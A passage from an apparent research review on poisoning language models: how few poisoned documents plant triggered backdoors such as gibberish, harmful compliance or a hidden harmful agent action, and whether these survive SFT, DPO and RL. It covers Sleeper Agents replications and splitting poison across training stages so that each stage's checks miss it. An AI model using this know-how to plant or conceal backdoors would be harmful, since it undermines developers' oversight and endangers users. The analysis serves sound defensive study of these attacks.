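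Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned to make an AI agent take a harmful action on a user's computer. After post-training, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, which raises all three figures.

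Larger models' greater sensitivity to poisoned documents could therefore offset some of the dilution by clean data. But dilution also seems to have little effect on its own, since Souly and colleagues saw similar results when they trained models of the same size on half or double the usual amount of data.

### A theory of damage to clean text

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poisoned data harms a model's predictions of ordinary text. They measure this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

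Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1

In experiments on models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training.

A simple argument gives a = 2. A small share ε of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance, so doubling the poison quadruples the increase in loss. This argument doesn't explain exponents such as 0.5 or 1.3.

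The proposed explanation is that useful information is concentrated in rare, extreme examples. Halder and colleagues study a linear regression in which the probability that a clean example exceeds size t is t^(−q), and they cap extreme values at a threshold τ. A high threshold keeps more of the rare clean information but gives each poisoned example more influence. The best threshold balances the two, and the balance depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter:

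- **Limited data:** Each parameter has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one can dominate it. The excess error is roughly τ^(−q) + ετ², which at the best threshold gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- **Ample data:** Every parameter has many examples of both kinds, so the poison is diluted everywhere. The excess error is roughly (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)², which gives ε^(2−2/q).

With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. Simulations of the regression matched both exponents. The link to language models is less rigorous, because it requires treating limited training time as a kind of threshold and assuming that training reaches a particular balance point, which the researchers acknowledge is still a hypothesis.

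The theory doesn't describe triggered behavior, so it neither supports nor contradicts the constant count. It predicts damage from ε, the poisoned share of the dataset. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the dataset grows, ε shrinks, and so does the predicted damage to the model's performance on clean text. But the response to a trigger can stay strong, so a developer who looked only at perplexity on ordinary text could miss a fully learned backdoor. The theory's experiments also used larger poisoned shares than most attack studies, so they provide little evidence about attacks with as few as 250 documents.

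### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data made a planted behavior much stronger in some cases, so the number of poisoned documents is not all that matters. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from text written by a copy of itself.

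A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, in reply to prompts without that name, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and none without it. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the behavior. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, settle the question. A simple regression gives the fraction of the behavior that the model learns:

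L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c are constants. The variable q, which is unrelated to the q in the previous theory, measures how similar the clean task is. With the illustrative values a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76. With 100 poisoned examples, L stays near 0.06 however much clean data there is.

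The experiments also showed a minimum count of about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. Adding still more clean data weakened the behavior again once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. That limit can't be universal, since the poisoned documents in the large pretraining runs were much sparser than that.

Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison that is unusually weak by itself, so the effect may be uncommon. It may still help explain why the poisoned share of the training data mattered so little in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Pretraining always includes plenty of text without the trigger, and their fine-tuning data paired every poisoned request with one without the trigger, which the model refused.

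### Behaviors more complex than gibberish

Gibberish is an easy behavior to learn, because almost any output counts as gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't show that an attacker could plant a complex policy, such as stealing data, in a frontier model. Two fine-tuning studies help test how far the constant count extends. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted compliance with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a hidden action in an AI agent, using 161 training runs.

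| Behavior | Source | Poisoned examples needed | Other data tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, in pretraining | Souly and colleagues | Between 100 and 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Switching languages, in fine-tuning | Souly and colleagues | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total |
| Harmful compliance, in fine-tuning | Tan and colleagues | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total |
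| Hidden agent action, in fine-tuning | *SilentCall* | 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |

In the agent experiment, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the behavior reliably, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. The count still mattered more than the share, but the behavior took over ten times as many poisoned examples as harmful compliance did. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a much weaker test of dilution than the other experiments. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) similarly found that a hidden loyalty appeared in 55% to 65% of tests whether the poisoned share was 12.5% or about 3%.

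It is unclear whether complex behaviors need a larger but still constant number of examples. The studies used different models, training settings and definitions of success, so their counts aren't directly comparable. No experiment has varied the complexity of a behavior while keeping the rest of the setup fixed.

The only result here for a complex behavior planted in pretraining gives less support to the idea that a small, constant number of documents is enough. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison for their 4-billion-parameter agent from 0.1% of the data to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the success rate for one type of trigger fell from 20% to 1.4%. Yet 2,500 documents is ten times as many as it took to train a model three times the size to produce gibberish. The 1.4% figure comes from a single run. The researchers also measured it after post-training, so the model may have learned the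 behavior and then lost most of it.

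## Whether behaviors planted in pretraining survive post-training

Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can plant a simple behavior in pretraining and that further clean text slowly weakens it, but they did not test whether it survives realistic post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already tested this with more poisoned data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned, then applied SFT and DPO with clean data meant to make the models helpful and safe.

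### Three of four planted behaviors lasted

The researchers planted one behavior per model and counted it as persistent if the finished model measurably differed from a clean one, even if the behavior did not work reliably.

| Planted behavior | Needs a trigger? | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Appeared on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
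| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Favoring one brand or stating a false fact | No | Shifted toward the planted answer on new questions |

Harmful compliance was the only planted behavior that did not survive post-training, and the post-training data directly opposed it by including safe replies to harmful requests. But when the trigger was present, the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text instead of responding normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, the result is better evidence of the models' weakness than of how thoroughly post-training removes this behavior.

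The brand preferences are the closest match to safety training, because a developer wants safety text to change a model's behavior in general, not only after a trigger. The preferences lasted, but the post-training data probably contained little about those brands and so didn't counteract them. The test also compared the probabilities of two prewritten answers instead of looking at what the models wrote.

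The researchers repeated the gibberish experiment with less and less poison to find the smallest amount whose effect survives post-training. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The lowest share that clearly worked was 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, and the next amount tested was 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues before any post-training fall between these two amounts, at 420,000 tokens. The gibberish behavior may therefore need little more poison to survive post-training than to be planted, although the two studies used different documents and models.

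### Behaviors planted after pretraining

Earlier in 2024, Evan Hubinger and others reported in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training failed to remove harmful behavior tied to a trigger. They tried SFT, RL and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalizes it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Hubinger's team planted the behavior after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The result therefore doesn't show that behavior planted by a small amount of malicious data during pretraining would survive safety training.

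Even the result for late doses varies widely between models. In a later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, researchers planted a similar behavior in five models based on Llama 8B and 70B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from only one of them. Fine-tuning on answers in pirate slang removed all or most of it from four. The behavior returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed it without erasing it.

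In some runs, the behavior faded early in clean training, then returned as that training continued. A developer who tested the model only once could have done so at the low point and missed the return. In the 70B models, tripling the learning rate let pirate training remove the behavior in less than a tenth of the steps. More training on the planted behavior generally made it last longer.

The stages of post-training also differ in how much of a planted behavior they remove. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in three coding agents, SFT on clean data cut a behavior planted after pretraining from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and RL barely changed what remained.

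### An agent's planted action at each stage

Hu and colleagues planted a harmful action in AI agents of three sizes by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. They then put the agents through clean SFT, DPO and RL, testing them after each stage. The middle columns of the table show how often at least one of 32 tries produced the action, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows how often a single try produced it.

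| Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Range across runs, after RL | Single try, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

The base models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the behavior became visible only after SFT taught them the format. This makes it look as though SFT strengthened the behavior, and the figures can't show how much of the original dose's effect SFT removed.

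DPO and RL removed very little of the planted behavior. Both stages were short, with about 9,400 preference pairs for DPO and 200 practice tasks for RL. Lu and colleagues used 60,000 pairs in the DPO that weakened their models' refusals, so more post-training might have removed more of the planted behavior.

All three models were trained on the same amounts of poison and clean text, so dilution can't explain the differences between sizes. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But the larger models may have learned the association better before post-training, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Chance also matters a lot, since identical settings produced results from 24% to 84% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

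Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned models' average benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of the clean models', and after post-training the poisoned models almost never took the action without the trigger.

### Much smaller doses

With a different trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model took the action on only 10.5% of prompts on average, again counting any success in 32 tries. The drop from 20% to 1.4% when the researchers cut the dose 200-fold came from single runs of this weaker version. At a tenth of the full dose, the rate was even lower, at 0.8%.

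The smallest dose produced a higher rate than one 20 times as large. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which is probably right. Still, the rate on the same tasks without the trigger was zero, so some effect of the smallest dose seems to have survived post-training. The effect was very weak, as single tries succeeded only about once in 1,400.

Further single runs with this trigger were just as erratic. The same 50,000 poisoned documents left a rate of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The larger models had more clean text in these runs, so their poisoned share was smaller. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with either model size or poisoned share, so chance is the most likely explanation for much of the variation.

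With 250 documents, the rate was zero in all five runs, which covered both triggers and included a 4-billion-parameter model. That many documents reliably plant gibberish, but they were not enough to leave a harmful action in a finished agent. The rate was already zero after SFT, so the models may never have learned the action, or SFT may have removed it.

### Stating a rule or acting it out

The most relevant finding for safety training is that stating a rule in the training text produced the behavior more often than demonstrating it in dialogues. All the agent results above come from documents that state a rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how an AI is expected to behave. Hu and colleagues also trained models on dialogues in which an assistant acts out the rule, with the dialogues making up the same share of the training data. After the full pipeline, the 4-billion-parameter model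 took the action on 92.7% of prompts when trained on the stated rule and on 3.2% when trained on the dialogues. With the other trigger, the rates were 10.5% and zero.

They suggest this may be because a dialogue teaches a pattern of response, which the mostly clean dialogues of post-training can overwrite, whereas a stated rule teaches something more like a belief about what a situation calls for. On this account, clean examples of an agent at work don't contradict that belief, so the model can still act on it in a chat format absent from the poisoned text. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that models can act on false facts learned only from synthetic documents.

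Other results complicate this account. Zhang and colleagues used only dialogues, and three of their four behaviors lasted, so dialogues can evidently have a lasting effect when the behavior is as simple as gibberish or a brand preference. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about a fictional charter and got a much weaker effect when they replaced worked examples with pure description. Their examples appeared inside documents, not as chat transcripts, so demonstrations may help when the same text also explains the rule.

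The comparison between rules and dialogues also changed more than one thing. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the dialogues in 20, and variety made a large difference in the experiments with invented biographies. The dialogues also used different chat formats from the finished agent's. That mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the dialogues in the 2024 study had it too, but it might matter more when the planted behavior is a precise action than when it is gibberish.

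The models trained on dialogues may not have lost the behavior in post-training. They may have learned it poorly, or in a form that did not carry over to the new chat format. A better experiment would match the two sets of documents in token count, topic and style, then test each base model on prompts that resemble its own training text. If both base models showed the behavior and only the one trained on dialogues lost it later, post-training would be the likely cause.

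If the belief explanation is right, a model that learned the rule from prose should be able to state it when asked, and clean documents that contradict the rule should weaken the behavior more than clean chats do. Hu and colleagues did not test either prediction.

If the explanation is right and applies to good behavior too, the effects of pretraining text that explains why an AI declines harmful requests might last longer than those of sample refusals. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned a constitution better from documents than from questions and answers, which is consistent with this. But later training works against refusals more than it did against this planted action, since preference data that rewards helpfulness can directly discourage refusing.

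### Small doses at several stages

A planted behavior that seems to have disappeared can also make a later dose of poisoned data more effective. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted compliance with harmful requests in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They poisoned a small share of the 4,500 refusal examples in SFT, then ran DPO or RL. Poisoning 2% of them (90 examples) was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Clean DPO or RL then brought the rate close to zero.

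They then poisoned some of the DPO data as well. The table shows the results for the smallest model.

| Poisoned share of SFT refusals | Poisoned share of DPO pairs | Attack success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers conclude that splitting a fixed dose between the two stages works better than putting it all in one. But splitting beat DPO alone by only about 7 points, and adding the percentages is misleading because they are shares of different datasets. The SFT dose in the third row is only about 23 examples. The last row is better evidence about the effect of timing. Its percentages add up to more than those in the third row, but the attack worked much less often with less of the poison in DPO, so the later dose seems to matter more.

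The interaction was stronger in RL, where a second model trained on preference pairs scores the answers. Poisoning either 5% of those pairs or the SFT data alone had almost no effect. Poisoning both made the larger models comply with many harmful requests, though the smallest model was resistant. A developer who checked each stage separately could have judged both sets of poisoned data harmless.

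A behavior planted early can still fade in later training. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between poisoned SFT and poisoned RL, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost most of the planted behavior, and the poisoned RL did not restore it.

The same effect could help a developer. Ung and colleagues nearly restored a model's lost accuracy on safety tasks with about 110 of the original examples, and a Gemma model relearned a behavior faster when its first round of training had been longer. In all these cases, a test of current behavior alone would have missed what remained of the earlier training. But all of this training came after pretraining. Sanderson and colleagues leave open how poisoned pretraining data would combine with a later dose, and nobody has tested whether a small set of refusals late in post-training works better in a model that was trained on safety text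 early.
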